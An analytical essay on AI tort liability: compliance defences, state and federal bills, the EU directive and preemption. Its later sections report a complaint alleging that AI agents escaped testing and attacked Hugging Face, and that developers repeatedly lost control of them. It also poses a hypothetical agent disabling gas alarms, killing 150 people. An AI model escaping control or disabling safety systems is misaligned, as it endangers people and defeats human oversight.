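Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliably safe. A regulator can require the best precautions known today, but a developer also needs a reason to invent better ones. Weil wants developers to ask what would make their models safe, not "what boxes they have to check" to satisfy California's attorney general. Weil hopes liability will encourage improvements like Precaution B.

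Weil accepts that ordinary damages are too weak if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, and proposes compulsory insurance as one remedy. In the example, precaution A becomes worthwhile to the developer once it and its insurer can together pay more than $5 billion, because 0.6% of $5 billion is $30 million. The developer has $3 billion, so it would need just over $2 billion of cover. This works only if the insurer understands the risk well enough to charge less when the developer adopts A. An insurer may also refuse to cover a model it considers too dangerous, which Weil regards as an advantage.

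The other remedy is punitive damages when a model causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Suppose ten such incidents occur for every $10 billion catastrophe, and the developer could pay only $3 billion of the catastrophe's cost. A court could cover the remaining $7 billion by adding $700 million to the award for each smaller incident, so that on average the developer would pay for the whole risk. But juries would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and they could easily get this wrong, so the proposal would alarm people who already think that courts overstate harm.

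Weil and Ramakrishnan both want regulation as well as tort law. But Weil is concerned about undiscovered precautions and Ramakrishnan about secrecy, and neither concern supports a defence for developers that simply follow a list of rules.

### Does an AI regulator know enough to set a ceiling?

A regulator that sets a minimum standard only has to know that certain precautions are worth their cost. For example, it can require developers to protect their models' weights against theft without knowing every other way to make a model safer. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2005) shows that a minimum standard can fully correct for a weak tort system in various circumstances, and that it doesn't have to be exact, because any standard within a certain range works equally well.

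A full compliance defence turns the regulatory standard into a ceiling, because developers gain nothing in court by exceeding it. This is justified only if the regulator knows that no further precaution is worthwhile. An AI regulator is unlikely to know this soon, because people can use the same model to write software, do scientific research or plan an attack, whereas the FDA usually approves a drug for particular uses. Developers also discover new abilities and weaknesses in a model after they release it.

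A government may know more than developers about some dangers. For example, its intelligence agencies might know which groups are trying to make a pathogen. Shavell also considered a regulator with this advantage. In his numerical example, the regulator set a higher minimum standard when it knew the danger was greater than companies believed, but keeping liability as well still gave the best result.

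A regulator could set a ceiling on the care required in narrower matters it had studied properly. Suppose it compares daily and weekly security checks and finds that daily checks cost far more and prevent almost no extra attacks. It would then have good reason to tell courts not to treat weekly checks as careless. But a strict-liability claim doesn't depend on how often the developer checked. To justify a defence to that claim, a regulator that had identified every worthwhile precaution would still have to know whether each release was worth the remaining risk.

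## Which AI liability bills would make compliance a defence?

Three American bills from 2025 and 2026 would have protected AI developers from lawsuits in return for publishing documents or obtaining a private certificate. None has become law with that protection. Illinois shelved its bill and passed another that does not affect tort claims, California removed the protection before enacting its bill, and the federal bill did not get past a Senate committee. The economic case for a full defence depends on a regulator that knows which precautions are worthwhile, but none of the three bills required an official to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

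### Illinois: a shield for the largest disasters

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, in February 2026. It covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. Such a company would not be liable for "critical harms" if it met three conditions:

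1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The shield would have blocked negligence claims as well as strict liability. A developer that was merely careless would have owed nothing.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something without meaningful human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it.

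Under these definitions, a careless developer could have owed the full amount if its model, acting alone, did $900 million of damage, but nothing if it did $1.1 billion. If a human hacker directed the model throughout, the shield would not have applied, however large the damage. Developers' limited assets already weaken liability for the worst disasters, and the shield would have removed the liability that remained.

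The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the tests, danger thresholds and safeguards the developer had chosen for itself. It had to explain "whether and how" outsiders would assess the models, so a developer could comply without any outside assessment. The developer could also redact trade secrets. No official or auditor had to check the documents, so a court might be the first to examine them properly, after a disaster.

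The second condition also stopped applying at release. If a developer's protocol promised to monitor users for signs of weapon-making, but the company closed its monitoring team a month after launch, it would have kept its protection from liability unless the closure was reckless.

A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. This exception could have protected the developer from liability for a danger it had failed to anticipate.

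### Compliance by way of Brussels or Washington

Under SB 3444, a developer with a broadly similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Following another state's similar framework would also be enough. OpenAI had asked California for something similar in August 2025, in a letter from its chief global affairs officer, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

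An agreement with a federal agency would also have qualified. It had to let the agency test the developer's models and publish information about models already on the market. The models did not have to pass the tests, so the agreement would still have counted even if the agency had found that a model gave dangerous help with pathogens.

Releasing the model after such a warning might well be reckless, in which case the developer should have lost its shield. But a developer with a qualifying agreement was treated as having "complied with subsection (a)", which also contained the rule against recklessness. The developer could have argued that its agreement satisfied that rule too. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because an agreement to allow testing does not show how carefully a company later behaved. The drafters could have avoided the argument by referring only to the two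 publication conditions.

### OpenAI's change of position

In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. She warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this".

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for very little.

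The Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As PPC Land describes it, the question did not mention the bill's conditions for the exemption, so the poll is weak evidence about this bill. But Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief.

In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the "liability safe harbor" in SB 3444, according to a Transformer article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Niedermeyer said the company had backed the bill because it would help bring state and national standards together, and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

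This distinction is hard to maintain. SB 3444 did not require anyone to publish a protocol or a report. Publication was only a condition of the shield, so the bill would have done almost nothing without the shield.

The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for *SB3444* several times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

### What Illinois passed instead

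OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. From 2028, they must also undergo an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

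SB 315 does not protect compliant developers from tort claims. Section 30 of the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, preserves existing duties, rights and remedies. The statute also gives victims no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The new law also lets developers comply by following federal rules, but on much stricter terms than SB 3444. The federal rules must be substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter, and must include independent audits. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois statute. A developer that follows them is in compliance "with this Act", which protects it from an Illinois penalty but not from a victim's lawsuit.

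### Immunity when a professional uses the tool

The RISE Act, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 as *S. 2081* (2025), dealt with more ordinary harm. It would have made developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer had to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. A model card describes how the developer trained and tested the product and what its limits are. A model specification is, broadly, the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer also had to tell professionals clearly about the product's known failures and suitable uses.

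This was a better deal for the public than SB 3444. A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and had to justify each redaction in writing. The rule for model cards was weaker, because a card only had to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If every company disclosed little, an uninformative card might meet that standard.

Nobody had to approve the documents. The immunity did not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and a developer could lose it by failing to report a new problem. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its diagnostic tool misreads images from one brand of scanner. It has 30 days to update its documents but does nothing. On April 10 a doctor who doesn't know about the problem relies on the tool and misses a tumour. If an update would have prevented the mistake, the developer has no immunity. If the doctor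 had made the same mistake on March 20, the developer would still have been immune unless it had been reckless.

The patient could sue the doctor in either case, but the claim would fail if the doctor had used the tool reasonably. The patient harmed in March would then probably recover nothing from anyone.

The immunity extended beyond claims by the professional's client. Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to design a dam, and an error by the tool causes the dam to flood a town. The residents never saw the model card and did not choose the engineer, but the bill's wording seems to bar their claims against the developer too. Because the immunity would have overridden state law, a state that made frontier developers strictly liable could not have applied that rule to the flood.

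The bill did not cover most deliberate misuse, such as a criminal's attack on a hospital, because the user would not be serving a client. It also left state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation in place. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, but Congress had not enacted it by December 1, 2025, the start date in its text.

### California's private certifiers

In its original form, California's SB 813 was the only one of the three bills to require someone outside the company to examine a model. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage caused by the product, except claims of intentional misconduct.

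That defence was wider than the Illinois shield in two ways. It would have covered harm of any size, and because certification was meant to show that a developer took "heightened care", a certified developer could have used the defence even if it had been reckless.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sharply criticises the proposal. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The bill required the attorney general to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry, but it set no threshold for independence and let certifiers audit their own. The attorney general could not change a certifier's plan. The committee also objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause.

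If a certified product caused significant harm, the attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation. That might have helped protect others later, but it would not have helped the first victims, because the developer only had to show that its product was certified when they were injured.

Unusually, the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue businesses, both opposed the bill.

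By May 2025 the defence had become a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This change would matter if California adopted strict liability for frontier AI. The original defence would have defeated a strict-liability claim, but the presumption would not, because strict liability applies even to a developer who took reasonable care.

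The bill then became a plan for auditing standards. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) described a January 2026 version that proposed a state commission and "independent verification organizations". In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described a version with minimum and advanced safety standards, and listed no protection from liability. The final version also dropped the commission.

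Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to be audited. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate verification organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

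This is close to the ordinary rule on compliance in negligence cases. The provision can also help the victim. It refers to an audit that "has been performed", whether or not the developer passed, so an auditor's warning that the developer ignored would also be relevant.

In a strict-liability claim, an audit could help the developer argue that its work is not abnormally dangerous, but it would help little once a court or legislature had decided that the work is.

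BSA, a software trade group, objected in August that state designation of auditors might lead people to expect developers to use one even where other safeguards suited them better. Jurors who shared that expectation might think a developer careless if it chose not to have an audit. The statute limits that risk slightly, because it does not create liability solely for failing to meet a standard.

### A strict-liability bill with no list of defences

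The ARCH Act, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been, including many disasters for which SB 3444 would remove their liability. The two bills share a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but the ARCH Act also covers large numbers of injuries and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

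The ARCH Act does not make regulatory compliance a defence, but it doesn't expressly rule it out. Section 4(b) rejects only the argument that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. One of the bill's findings describes strict liability as applying regardless of "compliance with industry practice", which is different from compliance with a statute or licence.

The bill does limit liability in other ways. It exempts cloud companies, ordinary users and businesses that build products on someone else's model, provided they are not under common control with a developer. A company that publishes its model's weights is liable for harm from later uses of them only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and occurred within five years.

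The most difficult wording is in section 5(a), which declares frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law of this State". In many states, the common law might exempt someone who had a legal duty to carry on such an activity. If the government ordered a developer to keep running a model, the developer could argue that the bill includes this public-duty exception.

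The developer would have two good arguments. Courts usually assume that when a legislature borrows an established legal term, it also accepts the term's established limits. And section 4(b) rules out one defence by name, so a court might infer that the others remain.

The victim would reply that section 5(a) only classifies the activity, while section 5(b) imposes the liability, covers "all catastrophic harm", and contains no express exception. A train carrying dynamite is just as dangerous when the railroad has a duty to run it. The Restatement treats the exception as a reason not to apply strict liability to an abnormally dangerous activity, rather than as part of the definition of one.

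The victim's reading seems better to me on the text, though a court could reasonably disagree.

The result could also differ by state. Iowa courts have rejected the public-duty exception for railroads, and a federal judge predicted that California courts would too, so importing the common law might not help the developer in either state. The same wording could protect the developer in Washington, where the Ninth Circuit expected the courts to adopt the exception.

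A drafter could delete the reference to the common law, but the declaration may also help people whose losses are too small for the ARCH Act. Suppose a model acting alone destroys $40 million of a factory's machinery. The factory's owner could not use the Act unless the damage also disrupted critical infrastructure. But section 8 preserves common-law claims, and the owner could argue that the legislature had already settled that frontier development is abnormally dangerous.

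It would be safer to keep the declaration and add a clause such as this:

> In a strict-liability claim under this Act or at common law, it is not a defence that the developer complied with a law, licence, standard or contract, or acted under a legal duty. The only defences are those listed in this section.

The second sentence works like CERCLA's "subject only to", and would require the legislature to decide which defences it wanted. A state still could not remove federal protections, such as the immunity for companies that follow orders under the Defense Production Act.

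The drafters should also narrow section 7(c), which cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act. The aim is to stop developers from passing the cost to their customers. Read literally, though, the section could also cancel a developer's liability insurance, or a state agency's promise to cover the risks of work it commissioned, even though both would make it more likely that victims are paid.

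### When the law itself causes the defect

The European Union has a much narrower compliance defence. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

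A manufacturer escapes liability under Article 11 if it proves that the defect was due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. Compliance alone isn't enough. Suppose a law requires every AI system that controls a power grid to accept an emergency override code in a fixed format, and an attacker uses a weakness in that format to injure people. The developer could rely on the defence because the law required the weakness. If the law required only some kind of override and the developer designed a weak one, the defence would fail.

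Breaking the rules affects liability much more than following them does. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption.

AI developers may find another defence in Article 11 more useful. It applies if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. EU countries can restrict this defence in some circumstances.

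Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a defective model disrupted a hospital, a patient injured as a result might receive compensation, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its computers.

SB 3444 would therefore have made the EU's code of practice a stronger defence in Illinois than it is in Europe. A developer that agreed to follow the code could have avoided liability for a catastrophe in Illinois, whereas in Europe following the code would not excuse a defect unless the law had required that defect.

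### The texts side by side

| Text | What the developer must do | Who checks | Claims barred | What defeats the protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release, or qualify through EU, federal or other state rules | Nobody before a lawsuit | All civil claims for critical harms | Intent, recklessness or failure to meet the publication conditions | Returned to the Assignments committee in May 2026 |
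| RISE Act | Publish a model card and specification, explain known limits, and update within 30 days | Nobody before a lawsuit | Civil claims over errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, or a missing update that causes harm | Not enacted |
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Hold a certificate when the injury happens | A private body designated by the attorney general | Claims for personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct or loss of the certificate | Replaced by amendments |
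| California SB 813, as enacted | Nothing, because audits are voluntary | An auditor, if the developer hires one | None | No protection to defeat | Signed in September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, and have yearly audits from 2028 | Independent auditors and the attorney general | None | No protection to defeat | Signed in July 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Pay for catastrophic harm, however careful it was | The courts | None expressly, but common-law exceptions might apply | Depends on the state's common law | Model bill for state legislatures |
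| EU Product Liability Directive | Prove that a legal requirement caused the defect | The courts | Claims under the directive over that defect | Evidence that the law allowed a safer design | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

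## Would federal approval of AI models block state strict-liability claims?

Under most 2026 federal proposals, approval would probably not block an ordinary state claim that releasing a frontier model was an abnormally dangerous activity. Approval would more easily block a claim that the developer's warning was too weak, and Congress could write a clause that blocks both claims. As of December 2026, no federal statute licenses frontier models, so a developer facing a lawsuit has no binding federal approval to rely on.

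### Federal review without a licence

Federal officials examine some models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers share certain models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

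A developer could therefore tell a jury that officials had seen its model and allowed its release. That might help in a negligence case, but it would not defeat strict liability, just as recommended radiation limits without the force of law did not protect the companies at Hanford.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

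California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

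OpenAI's public reply did not mention federal approval or policy. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and listed the reports and safeguards it had produced since the attack. This amounts to an argument from industry practice, which is weaker than one from compliance because no public body has set the standard.

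A licence to release models would not have helped OpenAI much either. The attack came from experimental models during testing, before OpenAI would have applied for one. A developer would have a defence in a case like this only if a federal regulator had approved its testing methods as well as the finished product.

Other plaintiffs have relied on general law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm it attributes to ChatGPT, on ten counts that include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance. In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning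 to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These suits do not depend on any state statute about AI, so a federal law that displaced only such statutes would not affect them.

### Why the December 2025 order displaced nothing

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. He also directed the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make the states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

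None of this removed anyone's right to sue. State law gives way to a federal statute, or to a regulation that Congress authorised an agency to make. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains that the order is neither. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) adds that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules by executive order, and that Congress has not delegated that power. Trump's later order on glyphosate relied on an immunity that Congress had enacted in the Defense Production Act, but no such statute supports the AI order.

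Its own wording supports this. It describes measures to take "until such a national standard exists" and asks two presidential advisers to draft legislation for Congress. Their draft must leave alone state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure and government purchasing. Tort law is not on that list, so their draft could limit tort claims, although officials may add other topics to the list.

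The task force's legal theories also fit tort claims badly. One theory is that some state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices by forcing AI models to alter truthful answers. But a family suing over a death caused by a model is not asking the developer to make it alter truthful answers. A disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission might affect claims about warnings. However, Ropes & Gray points out that the commission's express power to preempt state law concerns telecommunications services, and the order does not explain how that power would extend to AI.

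The order could still matter in practice. The Department of Justice can appear in any state court to protect the interests of the United States, so it could support a developer that argues preemption. A legislature might also hesitate to make AI developers strictly liable if it feared losing broadband money. But companies must obey a state law until a court finds it preempted.

The order could not override state AI laws, and Congress has twice declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress later left a similar measure out of its annual defence bill.

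### Two bills that would displace some state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried a narrower approach in mid-2026 with a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law or regulation that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. States could have kept their generally applicable laws and their rules on what happens after deployment, including how companies distribute and offer AI systems.

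The common law on abnormally dangerous activities covers blasting and crop spraying as well as AI, so a victim could fairly call it a law of general applicability. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), which interpreted similar wording, would also help her. A motorboat's propeller had killed a woman, and her husband sued the engine's manufacturer. A federal statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set different boat safety standards, but the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit, partly because those words most naturally mean statutes and regulations, not common-law claims.

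A statute modelled on the ARCH Act would be more vulnerable to preemption. It names frontier developers and declares their development work abnormally dangerous, so a court might find that it specifically regulates development. The victim could reply that the statute only makes developers pay damages and does not tell them how to build a model, but the Supreme Court treated damages as a form of regulation in *Riegel*, the balloon catheter case. Her claim would be stronger if she based it on the model's release, because the draft leaves states free to regulate distribution. A claim based on a judge's ruling that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous might therefore be more likely to survive than one based on a statute that says the same.

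Obernolte's next attempt was the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its version of July 22. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing information about catastrophic risks
- having outsiders audit or verify the developer's work
- reporting safety incidents to the government.

The bar covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", which is broad enough to include common-law duties, but the three areas it applies to are narrow. Making a developer pay for the harm its model causes does not require it to disclose, audit or report anything, so strict liability would probably survive even under a statute like the ARCH Act.

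It is less clear whether the bill would block a claim over a missing warning. Section 9 covers disclosures to "any State, member of the public, or other person" about what a model can do, if they relate to catastrophic risk. A warning to customers could easily fit that description. However, the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and the duty to warn people about dangerous products is much older than AI. The developer's best answer is *Durnell*, where Justice Kavanaugh refused to compare state and federal duties at such a general level. The developer could argue that a verdict demanding a specific warning about an AI model creates a new obligation, even if the legal principle behind it is old. The victim's reading is stronger because of the exception for general laws, but a court could disagree.

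The July bill would let Bonta's suit go ahead, because the laws he relies on apply to every business. But if the judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside auditor and report every loss of control to the state, OpenAI could challenge those parts of the order without disputing the claims. Both duties fall within section 9, and an order addressed to OpenAI targets an AI developer. An order to keep experimental models off the internet would be safer from such a challenge, because it would require no audit, disclosure or report.

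### From overriding state law to leaving it in place

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The effect on strict liability would have depended on what counted as a state AI law. If the phrase had covered only statutes about AI, common-law claims would have survived. But if courts had treated the federal duty of care as the only standard, victims would have had to prove carelessness.

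By December the leading bills had moved away from preemption. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues, who compare the three, call a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

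The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could hardly argue that Congress wanted to protect it from such claims if the same statute created them.

The absence of preemption is less conclusive for the other two bills. A statute can leave stronger state laws in place without mentioning tort claims, and a developer could then argue that a particular verdict conflicts with the federal scheme. An express savings clause for common-law claims would protect victims better, though not completely.

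### Would anyone decide that the model was safe?

In *Durnell*, Monsanto could rely on a binding decision by the EPA. Most of the AI proposals would produce something much weaker.

Under the Great American AI Act, federally licensed private auditors would have checked every six months whether a large developer had complied with the Act and whether its precautions against catastrophe were adequate. The July FRONTIER Act used similar auditors for the very largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The government would have approved the auditors and their methods and left the auditors to assess the developers.

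The July bill required an auditor to consider whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a judgment about safety, beyond a check of paperwork, but a private firm makes it and accepts that some risk of catastrophe may remain. A victim relying on strict liability could win without showing that the auditor was wrong.

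The judgment might matter earlier in the case. In a state that follows the Restatement (Second), a developer could cite it as evidence that the model's value to the community outweighed its dangers.

The July bill also gave auditors an immunity that it did not give developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had followed the Act and the regulator's rules could not be held liable, as a matter of law. Victims would have one fewer company to sue but a stronger case against the developer. If Congress had written a detailed immunity for auditors and none for developers, a court would have good reason to think it meant developers to remain liable.

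A power to block dangerous models is not the same as approval either. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A developer that had never received a suspension order might argue that the government was satisfied with its model. The manufacturer in *Sprietsma* made a similar argument based on the Coast Guard's decision, after studying propeller guards, not to require them. The Supreme Court held that this decision did not stop a state court from awarding damages.

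The MONITOR Act comes closest to the systems for pesticides and medical devices, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have little federal law to cite against a state claim.

| Proposal | Who would judge the model | Effect on state law | Ordinary common-law claim for an abnormally dangerous activity |
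|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private auditors | Bars laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Probably survives |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private auditors, with federal power to suspend a model | Bars new duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Very likely survives |
| Senate draft, September | The federal government could block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Unclear |
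| FRONTIER Act, revised version | A federal regulator could block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Very likely survives |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator must approve release | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Probably survives |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A federal regulator could block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place, and adds liability to third parties | Very likely survives |

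### An approved model and 150 deaths

Suppose Congress creates a licensing system and a federal office approves a new model for release. The office also approves the safety notice that the developer gives its customers. A chemical company then uses the model as an agent to run maintenance at one of its plants. Gas alarms keep interrupting the work, so the model turns them off. Chlorine leaks and kills 150 people who live nearby.

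Their families sue the developer in state court for $5 million each, or $750 million in total. They make two claims:

- Releasing the model was an abnormally dangerous activity, so the developer must pay however careful it was.
- The developer should have warned the chemical company that the model sometimes turns off safety systems. The company would then have kept it away from the alarms.

Assume that the state's courts accept the first kind of claim for frontier AI and that the families can prove causation. The developer pleads preemption, and the state judge must decide whether federal law blocks either claim.

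#### If the statute has an express preemption clause

The result depends on what the clause covers. If Congress copied the pesticide statute and barred states only from requiring different or additional warnings, the second claim would probably fail for the same reason as Durnell's. The first claim would probably survive, because the developer could pay the $750 million and leave the notice unchanged.

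The families could try to distinguish *Durnell* by showing that the office never considered whether the model might turn off alarms. That argument would be weaker if the statute required the office to certify that each notice contained all necessary warnings.

If Congress copied the broader clause for medical devices, which covers all safety requirements, it would be unclear whether federal law blocked the first claim. The developer would cite *Riegel*, but a court would have to extend that decision to a claim that alleges no defect.

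A clause that barred all civil claims over approved models would defeat both. The families would recover nothing from the developer unless Congress had also created a fund or another federal remedy, though they might still sue the chemical company.

#### If the statute has a savings clause

If the statute instead provides that approval "does not exempt any person from liability under common law", both claims should normally go ahead. But such a savings clause does not always prevent implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. The federal car-safety statute had a similar savings clause, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several ways of restraining passengers. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law preempted Geier's claim because it would interfere with that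 choice.

An AI developer could use *Geier* if the office had made a similar decision about alarms. For example, the office might have let developers choose between blocking their models from safety systems and requiring a person to confirm each change, because it wanted to learn which worked better. A claim that the developer should have chosen blocking would conflict with that policy. The families' first claim would be less likely to be pre-empted, since it does not criticise either choice.

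The warning claim could also fail if federal law barred the developer from changing the approved notice without permission, because the developer could not lawfully have added the warning on its own. A savings clause might not preserve a claim that required the developer to break federal law.

A federal savings clause that preserved only "generally applicable" state law would protect a common-law claim but might not protect one under a state statute aimed at frontier developers. A state that had adopted the ARCH Act would therefore want the clause to preserve claims under that Act by name.

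#### If the statute is silent

Without either clause, the developer would have to show implied preemption. It could argue that a full licensing system leaves no room for state law on AI safety. But *Silkwood* makes this difficult, because the Supreme Court allowed compensation under state law in that case even though nuclear safety was a federally controlled field.

The warning claim would depend mostly on whether the developer could have strengthened its warning without the office's prior approval. If it could, the case would resemble *Wyeth*, and the claim would probably survive unless the office would clearly have rejected the stronger warning. If it needed approval first, the case would resemble the generic-drug decisions, and the claim would probably fail.

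A developer facing a claim based on an abnormally dangerous activity could obey both federal and state law by paying damages, so it would have to argue that liability obstructs what Congress wanted. Suppose the office expected the model to produce $200 million of benefits a year, with a 1% yearly chance of a $750 million accident. The average harm is $7.5 million a year, so approving the model was sensible. If the developer earns $50 million a year from the model, it can bear that liability and still profit from releasing it, so the liability conflicts little with the approval.

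But if the company earns only $5 million because most of the benefit goes to other people, strict liability would give it a reason to withdraw a model that the office wanted people to have. The obstruction argument is then much stronger. I still expect it to fail in most cases, because a statute that lets companies release approved models doesn't normally require anyone to make the releases profitable. It could succeed if Congress had clearly made wide access to approved models one of the statute's aims.

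| Federal statute | Abnormally dangerous activity | Failure to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Bars different warnings | Probably survives | Probably barred |
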